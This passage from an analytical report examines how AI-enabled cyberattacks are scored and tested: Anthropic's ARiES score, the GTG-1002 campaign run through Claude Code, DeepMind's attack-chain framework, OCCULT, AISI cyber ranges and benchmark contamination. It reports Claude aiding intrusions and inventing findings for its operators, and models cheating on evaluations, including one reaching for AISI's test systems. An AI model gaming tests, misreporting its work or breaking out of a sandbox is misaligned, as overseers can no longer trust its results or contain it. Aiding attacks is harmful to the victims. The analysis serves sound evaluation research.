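The second possibility is serious because nearly all of the movement was from low to medium. Fewer than 1% of the 793 actors in the Verizon data (at most seven) rated high or critical. The text of the Navigator report doesn't give the score at which medium begins. If it were 45, an account scoring 46 would count towards the rise and one scoring 44 would not, though nobody could tell the two apart in practice. The average score over the whole year was 46.8. Averages for each half-year would show how much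 the scores changed.

Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. Better detection may catch more serious actors who would previously have gone unnoticed, which changes who is on the map. It may also raise the scores of the accounts on it, because the score uses the outputs of Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests. An account with the same conversations could then score higher in early 2026 than in the spring of 2025.

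Another possible explanation is that Claude improved. One part of the score measures how much the model can help with the harm a user requests. If the team scored each account by the model available at the time, the same request would score higher after an upgrade. The higher score would reflect a real increase in what AI contributes, but it wouldn't show that attackers had changed. Against all of these explanations, the team points to more low- and mid-skill actors using Claude in live operations. This is the best evidence for a real change, and a count of those actors in each half-year would strengthen it.

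### How ARiES turns signals into a score

The score's full name is the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It adds up three signals, and Guru and colleagues publish the maximum for each, which serves as its weight:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the actor's intent is, how skilled the actor seems, what threat intelligence is available and what the account did to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools.
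- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model can enable the harm and how the actor reached it. Claude Code and the API, through which other programs can use Claude, score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact (up to 30 points) combines the safety classifiers' scores with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

The total score places an account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical. It is less clear how the points divide within each signal. For example, a reader can't work out how many of the 35 points for Threat depend on skill.

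In ARiES, "vulnerability" describes what the attacker can get from the AI. The name is confusing because in an ordinary risk assessment it means a weakness on the victim's side, such as an accounts clerk who can log in with only a password. The score has no separate signal for the victim's defences, so the two manufacturers' different login rules would affect it only through the consequences.

The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, while Anthropic adds them. Suppose a hypothetical account has signals of 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying them gives 0, while their equal-weight average is 0.57. With Anthropic's published maximums, the account would get 31.5 + 28 + 0 = 59.5 points out of 100, assuming that points rise in proportion to the signals.

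Guru and colleagues use two scenarios to defend adding the score's components instead of multiplying them. In the first, an inexperienced user playing with a programming agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplication would give a score of zero because there is no malicious intent, even though the model has made something dangerous. In the second, someone openly malicious has built working malware that nobody has seen in use. Multiplication would again give zero, just when a warning would be most useful.

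Multiplication therefore gives a score of zero to cases that a safety team wants to catch early. It also treats "no known victim" as "no victim", which is a bad mistake for a company that seldom sees what happens after a conversation ends. Replacing the zero with an estimate would avoid this. With 0.2 for likely harm, the hypothetical account would score 0.14, which is low but still visible. But Anthropic would need a basis for that estimate, and addition works without one.

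Adding the three parts together hides how much each contributed to the score. A second invented account, with 17.5 points for threat, 14 for vulnerability and 28 for impact, also scores 59.5. The first account belongs to a capable and determined person with no known victim, while the second belongs to someone with less of a plan who may have done a great deal of damage. An investigator would want to warn a security team about the second immediately, but one who saw only the totals couldn't tell the two apart. Publishing the three parts next to the total would solve most of this problem.

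Addition is the better rule for deciding which account an analyst should read next. It is much worse for estimating expected harm, because an attacker with strong intent, a strong model and no chance of getting in can still score up to 70 points.

### Skill, breadth and the highest scores

In this data, attackers' technical skill and the number of techniques they command are only weakly related to the rest of their risk score, though security teams have often judged attackers by both. Guru and colleagues removed skill from ARiES before comparing the two, because a score that includes skill would correlate with it automatically. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score. Squaring these correlations shows that skill could account for about 8% of the variation and the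 number of techniques for about 7%.

The team also checked whether the ranking depended on Claude's grade of each attacker's skill. Without that grade, the top six actors kept the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96 with the original, so the skill grade isn't what puts actors at the top.

Skill and breadth are also only loosely related. According to Anthropic, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues remark that 16 techniques might have pointed to a well-resourced operation five years ago. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an investigator then would have counted what the attacker did on a victim's network, while Anthropic's count includes code that people only asked for. One request for a program with many features can add several techniques.

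The correlation of 0.28 may understate how much skill matters, for two reasons. Claude has to guess skill from prompts and tool use, and errors in those guesses weaken any correlation. The selection of accounts probably weakens it too. Anthropic could have noticed an account because its holder seemed skilled or because the requests were alarming, so it would mostly have missed unskilled people with mild requests. Without them, skill and danger look less related among the banned accounts than among everyone who misuses Claude.

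Actors who used only the chat window, only the API or only programming agents also had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This seems odd because the interface itself adds points to the score. It may add few points, other signals may have offset them, or the groups outside Claude Code may have been too small to show a difference, since at most about 166 of the 832 accounts did not use Claude Code.

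Risk scores varied with the kind of technique an account used. Lateral movement was by far the best predictor of a high score, and the 54 accounts with it averaged 56.4 points, almost ten above the overall mean. Several other techniques, including credential dumping (copying stored passwords out of a system) and web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server), were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as among all accounts.

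Some of these ratios depend on very few people. The whole dataset has fewer than 12 users of remote services, so if "highest-risk" meant the top tenth of accounts, a ratio of three would mean about three users. The group must in any case be larger than the seven actors in the high and critical tiers, because one user among those seven would make remote services more than ten times as common there as in the whole dataset.

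The link between lateral movement and risk may also come partly from how the score was designed. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells as carrying "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This could mean that the team assigned more points to those techniques, in which case accounts that used them were bound to score higher. It could also mean only that such accounts turned out to have high scores, which would be a finding. The value of the study's strongest marker depends on which meaning is correct.

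The team concludes that the actors who got the most uplift from AI were not necessarily the more sophisticated ones. The ARiES score can't support that conclusion, because it also gives points for intent and damage. An expert who showed clear intent and harmed a real victim would score well even if Claude had only saved them an hour of typing. The Vulnerability signal comes closest to measuring uplift, but it too measures what the model can do rather than what it added to the attacker's own abilities.

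### GTG-1002 as a test case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts over the following ten days and notified the affected organisations where appropriate.

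The operators chose the targets and left most of the other work to a framework built around Claude Code. The framework divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. It used mostly ordinary open-source security tools. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

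Anthropic estimates from the pace and pattern of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It is not obvious what that is a percentage of. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operators spent five to 20 minutes on review. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, people did about 3 to 5% of the work, measured by time. Their share may be much larger if the work is weighted by importance, since nothing crucial went ahead without their approval.

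Claude also frequently overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and so does anyone who classifies attacks from an AI company's logs. A summary that accepted a false claim of a stolen password would record a success that never happened. Anthropic investigated which intrusions had succeeded for GTG-1002, but it is unlikely to have done this for all 832 accounts.

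GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk actors. Several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques, and the most extreme actors in the Verizon data asked for help with 40 or 50. A ranking by number of techniques would have put GTG-1002 above the median but below actors whom Anthropic considers much less dangerous.

The count also varies, since MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists 26 entries for the operation, or 22 if only parent techniques count. None falls under Lateral Movement, Anthropic's strongest marker of a high-risk actor, so an analyst who searched MITRE's list for that marker would miss the most dangerous operation in the study.

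Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score of 100 to orchestration, the behaviour for which they want new categories in ATT&CK. Orchestration describes the attack well, as Claude even adapted to systems it had not expected, but it explains the score less convincingly because none of the three ARiES signals measures it directly. The Vulnerability signal gives points for an interface that could automate actions, but 80% of the actors used Claude Code, so those points would do little to set GTG-1002 apart. It may have reached 100 mainly because investigators knew that a state was behind it and that it had real victims.

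GTG-1002's score of 100 is also puzzling. It requires full points for every signal, but the skill grade takes account of whether an actor uses custom or commonplace tools, and GTG-1002 used mostly commonplace ones. Perhaps its framework counted as custom, or perhaps the formula cuts off totals above 100. Either way, an operation with ten times as many victims couldn't score any higher.

The case is still strong evidence against technique counts because it doesn't depend on ARiES. Anthropic had confirmed intrusions into major technology companies and government agencies before it published the score. The operation used 30 techniques, which shows that similar counts can accompany very different amounts of harm. The low-risk accounts with more than 30 techniques are weaker evidence, since nobody has shown what became of their plans. They may be harmless, or ARiES may have underrated them.

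Later cases suggest that orchestration may not distinguish the most dangerous actors for long. By September 2026, the way GTG-1002 operated had spread to every class of actor that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and publicly available frameworks offer much of the same automation. A label for orchestration can't separate a hacktivist from a spy service if both use it. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, however, so they are weak evidence of how common orchestration is among ordinary misusers.

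The same report looks at speed, scale and depth instead. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a breach of one software provider exposed data from roughly 200 of its customers. The time an attack takes and the number of victims are closer to what defenders care about than technique IDs. But using them to measure uplift requires an estimate of how long the same attackers would have taken without AI.

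### Whether the score tracks anything outside itself

ARiES scores measure how concerning a case is and are meant to help decide which actors and techniques deserve attention. Guru and colleagues write that the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". A high score can be justified even if the attack fails, just as a bank is right to look into a suspicious transfer that turns out to be harmless.

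The team reports only internal checks. Removing the skill grade and comparing the rankings shows that the score is robust to one design choice, but not that accounts with 60 points did more harm, or came closer to doing it, than accounts with 40. GTG-1002's score can't settle this either. Anthropic knew how serious the operation was long before it published the score, and would probably have revised a scoring system that gave the case a middling result. Investigators' judgement is also part of the Impact signal.

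Anthropic could run a better test with records it already has. It could score accounts on Threat and Vulnerability alone, leaving out Impact because it partly reflects the outcome being tested. It could then check whether investigators or victims later confirmed intrusions more often at higher scores. The confirmed cases would be few and skewed towards victims who noticed and reported the break-in. Even so, if those cases didn't score higher than the rest, the score would be hard to defend as a guide to danger.

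The test will become harder the longer Anthropic waits, because it is already expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high ARiES scores. This is a sensible safeguard, but Anthropic will then find more accounts that use those techniques, and the classifiers' outputs feed back into the Impact signal. Next year's map could show another jump in risk for this reason alone. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to rescore a sample of the old accounts with the new classifiers.

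## Benchmarks that test AI models along the attack chain

To measure how much work AI saves an attacker, someone has to estimate how much work the attack would have taken without it. People who break into systems for a living can give an AI company this estimate, which its logs can't provide. The company can then test whether a model could do the parts that take the most work. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They thought existing tests gave security teams too little to act on. For example, a hospital that learns a model is good at reverse-engineering software still doesn't know whether to spend money on email filters or backups.

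The team proposes choosing a set of typical attacks and re-estimating what each one costs an attacker as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a basket of goods. Cost matters because some stages have required more time or skill than most people have. For instance, an expert can take months to find a software flaw that nobody else knows about. If AI greatly reduces the time and skill needed for that stage, more people can carry out the whole attack.

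The method has four steps: choose the attacks, find the stages that cost attackers most, test models on those stages, and use the results to estimate how much the models would save attackers.

### Choosing the attacks

The team started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. A main source was the use of Gemini, Google's model, by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Many of the attempts were modest, such as reading up on a published flaw or getting help with a script. The paper's summary describes them as AI involvement "in cyber incidents", but some may never have led to an attack.

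The team chose seven types of attack based on these records, a public list of major attacks, and breach investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant. The types are phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting traffic between two parties, exploiting flaws unknown to the software's maker, and two kinds of attack on websites. They overlap because some describe how an attacker gets in and others describe a tool or a flaw. A phishing email that delivers malware belongs to two types, so adding up the savings across all seven would count some twice.

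The team chose attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for deciding what to test first, but it biases the sample, so large savings on these seven types wouldn't show that AI makes attacks in general much cheaper.

### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues divided each attack into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain. They used Mandiant's records to list likely hurdles, then consulted ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 highly damaging attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the Equifax data breach.

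Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each stage. All assumed the same attacker, a Google security expert of middling skill working without AI. Seven attacks got two estimates each, and for the other six, a second expert commented on the first expert's figures. The team priced a year of work at $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

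| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares malware or another tool | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on Objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain control | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | Gets the tool to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
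| Command and Control | Communicates with compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. Each share is the most that AI could save at that stage. The total saving can be estimated as the sum of each stage's share multiplied by the fraction of its cost that AI removes. Halving the cost of weaponization would save the attacker about 18% of the total. Making both installation and command and control free would save less than 10%.

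These figures are rough. The 2020 breach of the software company SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The experts all worked for Google, and a gang with cheaper labour would spend a larger share on equipment. The 13 cases were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so the shares may be quite different for someone extorting a mid-sized manufacturer.

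The Cyber Kill Chain's stages also hide lateral movement, which was Anthropic's best marker of a dangerous account. ATT&CK gives lateral movement its own column, but the Kill Chain has no stage for it. In their list of tested techniques, Rodriguez and colleagues put exploitation of remote services, which ATT&CK classes as lateral movement, under Installation, the cheapest stage. The experts may have counted lateral movement under Installation or Actions on Objectives, and the averages don't show which.

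A stage can also be important even if it takes little effort. The experts estimated the effort needed to repeat attacks that had worked, so a stage that takes 3% of the effort could still be the one where most intruders get caught.

### Fifty tests and one old score

The third step called for tests designed around each bottleneck, but in practice the team picked 50 existing tests from the library of a company called Pattern Labs. The library was unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each test the model had to find a "flag", a hidden piece of text it could reach only by completing the task. Some tasks involved exploiting a weakness in a single system, while others involved avoiding detection software or reaching a goal in a small simulated network.

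Each test gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for the tools, and let it run up to 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model tested in early 2025, solved 11 of the 50 tests: both warm-up tasks, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Current models are far more capable, so the score is now only of historical interest.

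It still shows how much a total depends on the mix of tasks. If the set had contained 28 easy tasks and eight medium ones, the model would have passed about 18 tasks at the same success rates, or 36% instead of 22%.

The results by skill are harder to interpret. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden, 30% at malware development, 11.11% at information gathering and 6.25% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The last two rates appear to be one success in nine attempts and one in 16, in which case one more success would have doubled either rate.

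Rodriguez and colleagues highlighted the high score for staying hidden, which they considered most relevant to the installation and command-and-control stages. These were the two cheapest stages in their own survey. The malware score probably mattered more for an attacker's budget because preparing tools is the most expensive stage, though the score for staying hidden may have mattered more for whether the attack worked.

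A pass shows that the model can do one task of a certain type when someone has set up the task, described the environment and placed the model at the right starting point. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that reached its command limit might have succeeded with more commands. Neither result directly measures how much an attacker would save by using AI. The framework's fourth step would compare the model's time and success rate with those of people working without AI and combine them in a "cost differential score". The published results, however, consist of success rates and a chart of potential cost reductions.

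A model with a low success rate can still save an expert a lot of time. Suppose a task takes an expert eight hours, while a model succeeds once in four attempts and each attempt takes the expert 15 minutes to set up and check. On average, the expert gets a success after an hour of work and saves seven hours. This works when failed attempts have no other consequences, as when someone is writing malware on their own computer. On the manufacturer's network, the first failure might set off an alarm and rule out a second attempt. Success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of task.

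The team concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but didn't give them breakthrough capabilities. They reached this view partly because the model made simple errors in commands and got stuck repeating small variations of the same idea. That judgement applied to a single model in early 2025. They also criticised most other tests for focusing on the exploitation of flaws and neglecting reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a compromised system, and this criticism has held up better.

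### OCCULT and tests labelled with ATT&CK

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), released a month earlier by a MITRE team, takes a different approach, presenting a framework for building tests and three trial benchmarks. The team wanted to avoid all-or-nothing puzzles and relate results to methods real attackers use.

According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, MITRE's OCCULT framework describes a test by the part of ATT&CK it covers (such as credential access), the model's role, and the reasoning required (such as planning or adapting after a failed attempt). The model may answer an attacker's questions, work alongside attack software or act alone. The penetration-testing study *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) also uses ATT&CK, selecting tasks by tactic to cover a wide range of methods and increasing levels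 of difficulty.

The role is the most useful addition, because an ATT&CK ID alone doesn't show what a model did to pass. OCCULT's first benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about attack techniques. The test changes details such as user names so that a model can't repeat a memorised answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, got more than 90% right. It therefore knew a great deal about attacks, but the questions don't test whether it could carry one out.

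The short version of the quiz covers 44 techniques in 30 questions, so some questions must involve more than one technique, and a wrong answer to one of those doesn't show which technique the model misunderstood. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on the short version and 91.8% on a longer one with 183 questions. The longer test revealed weak spots, including one form of password guessing, on which the models averaged less than 50%.

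The second benchmark tests whether models can find important accounts and possible attack routes in an artificial map of a company's user accounts. One of Meta's Llama models found 52.5% of the high-value targets. Specialist software already does this job, so even a model with a perfect score would be little help to an attacker who can use that software. It would be more useful to an attacker who can't, or in an agent that has to work without the software.

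In the third benchmark, models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulated network. Cyber Security News describes a test in which one model reached its goal in eight steps and left 32 traces, while another took 34 steps and left 200. A pass-or-fail score would rate these runs equally, even though defenders would have a better chance of catching the second attacker if they checked the traces. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, the OCCULT team also stresses measuring how well a model performs, how it adapts and how detectable it is.

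CyberLayer gives the same outputs as a real command line, so researchers can run several models under identical conditions and compare how they behave. But the simulator includes only the behaviour its designers built in. A model that leaves 32 traces there might leave more on an old network with many forgotten machines. How many of those traces would trigger an alert depends on the victim's monitoring.

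### From single tasks to whole networks

A model can pass separate tests for every stage of an attack and still fail to complete one, because each stage depends on the results of earlier ones. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, makes this criticism of isolated tasks in *CyScenarioBench*, its set of multistage tests. It also notes that the best models are approaching full marks on existing benchmarks, which makes them hard to tell apart.

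Cyber ranges test the whole sequence. The best-known ones for AI come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI describes them as simulated networks where experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. The model has to decide where to go next, so a range tests orchestration, which has no category in ATT&CK. These ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

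AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, so a slightly more reliable model can complete it far more often. A model that completed each step 96.3% of the time, with no retries, would finish the range in about 30% of runs. At 98.4% per step, it would finish in about 60%. This is only an illustration, because real models can retry and some steps are harder than others.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With only ten attempts each, chance may explain some of the gap. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial controls, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

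Cost figures for range tests should be read alongside success rates. The Decoder reports that a range test of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an $85 run succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $850 on average. A $1.19 run that never succeeds wastes the money, but attackers could afford to repeat it very often if nobody was watching.

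Completing The Last Ones shows that a model can carry out a long chain of dependent steps. But the network was small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately built a complete attack route into it. Real companies usually have weaknesses too, but those weaknesses may not form a complete route.

### Zero Energy and its test conditions

AISI removed the planted route from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a path by themselves in a network that has been through a security design review. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review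 its architecture.

The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gave them only the objective. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

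Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen a model work this way in its ranges before. Such work is stronger evidence of ability than following a planted route, because the designers couldn't have written the solution into the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

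The test conditions pull in both directions:

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Easier than for someone using the public version |
| Software protected the machines, but no security team watched or responded | Easier than against a well-monitored company |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier than an attack from outside |
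| Some Windows protections were off, and security updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than against a fully protected network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
| No person guided the models | Harder than for a skilled attacker working with them |

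The setup error mainly affects where the result belongs on the attack chain. AISI intended the models to take over machines at the edge of the network first, but a network configuration mistake let them reach protected internal services without doing so. Thesis9 reports that AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold. In ATT&CK terms, the models skipped much of Initial Access. They also didn't need to perform any Exfiltration, because obtaining the administrator's credential was enough to pass.

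In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside. This should show how much of the success was due to the mistake. A company that assumes somebody will eventually click on a bad link still has reason to worry about the present result, because its intruder would also start inside.

A bigger gap is that the test had no security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its experiments could have given defenders many chances to notice it. They might have cut off the machine it was using, or they might have missed the activity. AISI didn't test either case, so the result can't show whether the model could stay hidden or keep its access. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run, but the median run would have given defenders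 almost three times as long to respond.

Turning the safeguards off is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with that model. It may be more relevant to models that anyone can download and modify. The Decoder reports that such models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones. AISI warns that earlier gaps can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the most recent jumps in performance.

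Twelve passes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network reliably. If its true success rate were 75%, it would pass 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they amount to a sample of one for predicting how the model would do on other networks.

The gap between the two models is smaller on a broader test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). On Zero Energy, the rates were 100% and zero. The models probably differ less than the range results suggest, because an all-or-nothing test turns a moderate gap into a complete one when its difficulty falls between two models' abilities. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

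AISI believes its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, including the most serious, in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy supports the second. It is strong evidence that the models can devise new strategies, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack from beginning to end, because of the head start.

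The results undermine the assumption that only attackers with rare skills can get through a carefully designed network. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It is reasonable to advise organisations to reassess their risk, but the range can't measure the new level of risk for any of them.

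### What a pass is worth to an attacker

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used, $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. A person would almost certainly need longer than that to break into Zero Energy, so the saving on this part of an attack is probably large. The $168 doesn't cover choosing a victim, getting in or making money from the access, which a real attacker would also have to do.

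The saving also depends on the attacker's skill. An expert who could have broken in anyway saves time, while someone without the skills may become able to carry out an attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Zero Energy can't measure this difference because the models worked alone, and Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The American research institute RAND, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recommends making studies of people working with AI a standard part of these assessments. It suggests focusing them on bottleneck tasks where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. If researchers gave the same network to novices and experts, some with AI and some without, they could directly measure the cost of an attack without AI, which Rodriguez and colleagues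 had to ask ten experts to imagine.

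## How scores are gamed when real attacks do not check them

Comparing people's attacks with and without AI would produce better numbers, but some people would still have a stake in the results. Benchmark scores help to sell AI models, detection results help to sell security software, and a chart showing good coverage can help a security chief get a budget. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

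Credit scores can also be gamed, because a bank that lends to people with high scores gives applicants a reason to raise them in ways that don't make them any better at repaying. Some of the loans then go bad, and the bank can see that the score has stopped working. Scores for attacks and defences are seldom corrected this way, because little telemetry connects them to later outcomes. If the manufacturer's security software covers 90% of ATT&CK and nobody breaks in for a year, the software may have worked or nobody may have tried. If somebody does break in, the firm may not notice, and the vendor can keep advertising 90% coverage.

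This can happen without any bad faith. A model may score well simply because its training data included the answers.

### Models that know the answers or get round the test

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real faults in open-source software. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons.

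One reason was contamination, meaning the models had seen test material in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some of the problems. The other reason was bad grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In many cases, the hidden tests required something that the description didn't mention.

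Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that had not been trained on the answers would probably not score much above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Memorization may not explain the whole rise, because earlier models may have memorized some of the same answers. But a gap of a few points between two models no longer shows which is better at programming.

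Cyber benchmarks have similar problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating and had people confirm the successful attempts. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI distinguish between solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer during the test, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, models passed by finding solutions online in at least 0.3% of runs. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit a known software flaw, models passed by producing the required effect without using the flaw in at least 4.8% of runs.

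An average of 4.8% can hide larger distortions. CAISI reports that several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks among the 15 it examined. On a test that short, a model that finds a loophole in one task can gain 6.7 points over a model that doesn't. Failed attempts to game the tests were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none of the guesses was right.

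Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it checked, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, and set off a security alert. A pass obtained this way would not measure the intended skill, but it would still be evidence of ability, because in a cyber test the shortcut can itself be a break-in.

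Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat, which distorts comparisons between them more than a constant error would. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios, so subtracting them from scores on another test would not correct those scores.

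Evaluators can reply that they catch cheating before they publish. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge none of the reported results includes a successful cheat. Documented cheating rates are also small compared with recent gains in scores. If models cheated on 4.8% of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, that would account for about 11 solves, while GPT-6 Astra solved 52 more challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating would have to be almost five times as common, and confined to the newer model, to explain that gap. This is only a rough check, because the 4.8% is a lower bound and comes from older models. Cheating is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a much weaker reason to doubt the overall trend.

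### Security products and MITRE's evaluations

The best-documented contest over ATT&CK results involves security products. MITRE has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018, mainly to test software that watches a company's computers for signs of an intruder. Vendors volunteer their products for testing. In each round, MITRE studies real attackers and recreates their methods in an attack on a simulated company, as Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes.

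In the detection test, MITRE lets the attack run to its end and records what each product showed at every small step. A product may have missed the step, recorded it without judging it harmful, or raised an alarm with more or less explanation. The best result is an alarm that names the ATT&CK technique. A separate protection test shows whether and when the product blocks the attack.

MITRE doesn't score or rank the products, so vendors can calculate their own overall scores. MITRE Engenuity's *Terms of Use* forbid anyone to claim to have "won", but the research firm Forrester recalls that within minutes of one round, a vendor announced that it had "dominated".

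Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, checked one such figure. CrowdStrike had advertised 100% detection coverage in a round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. MITRE had divided that attack into 20 steps and 174 substeps, so the result depends on what counts as a detection:

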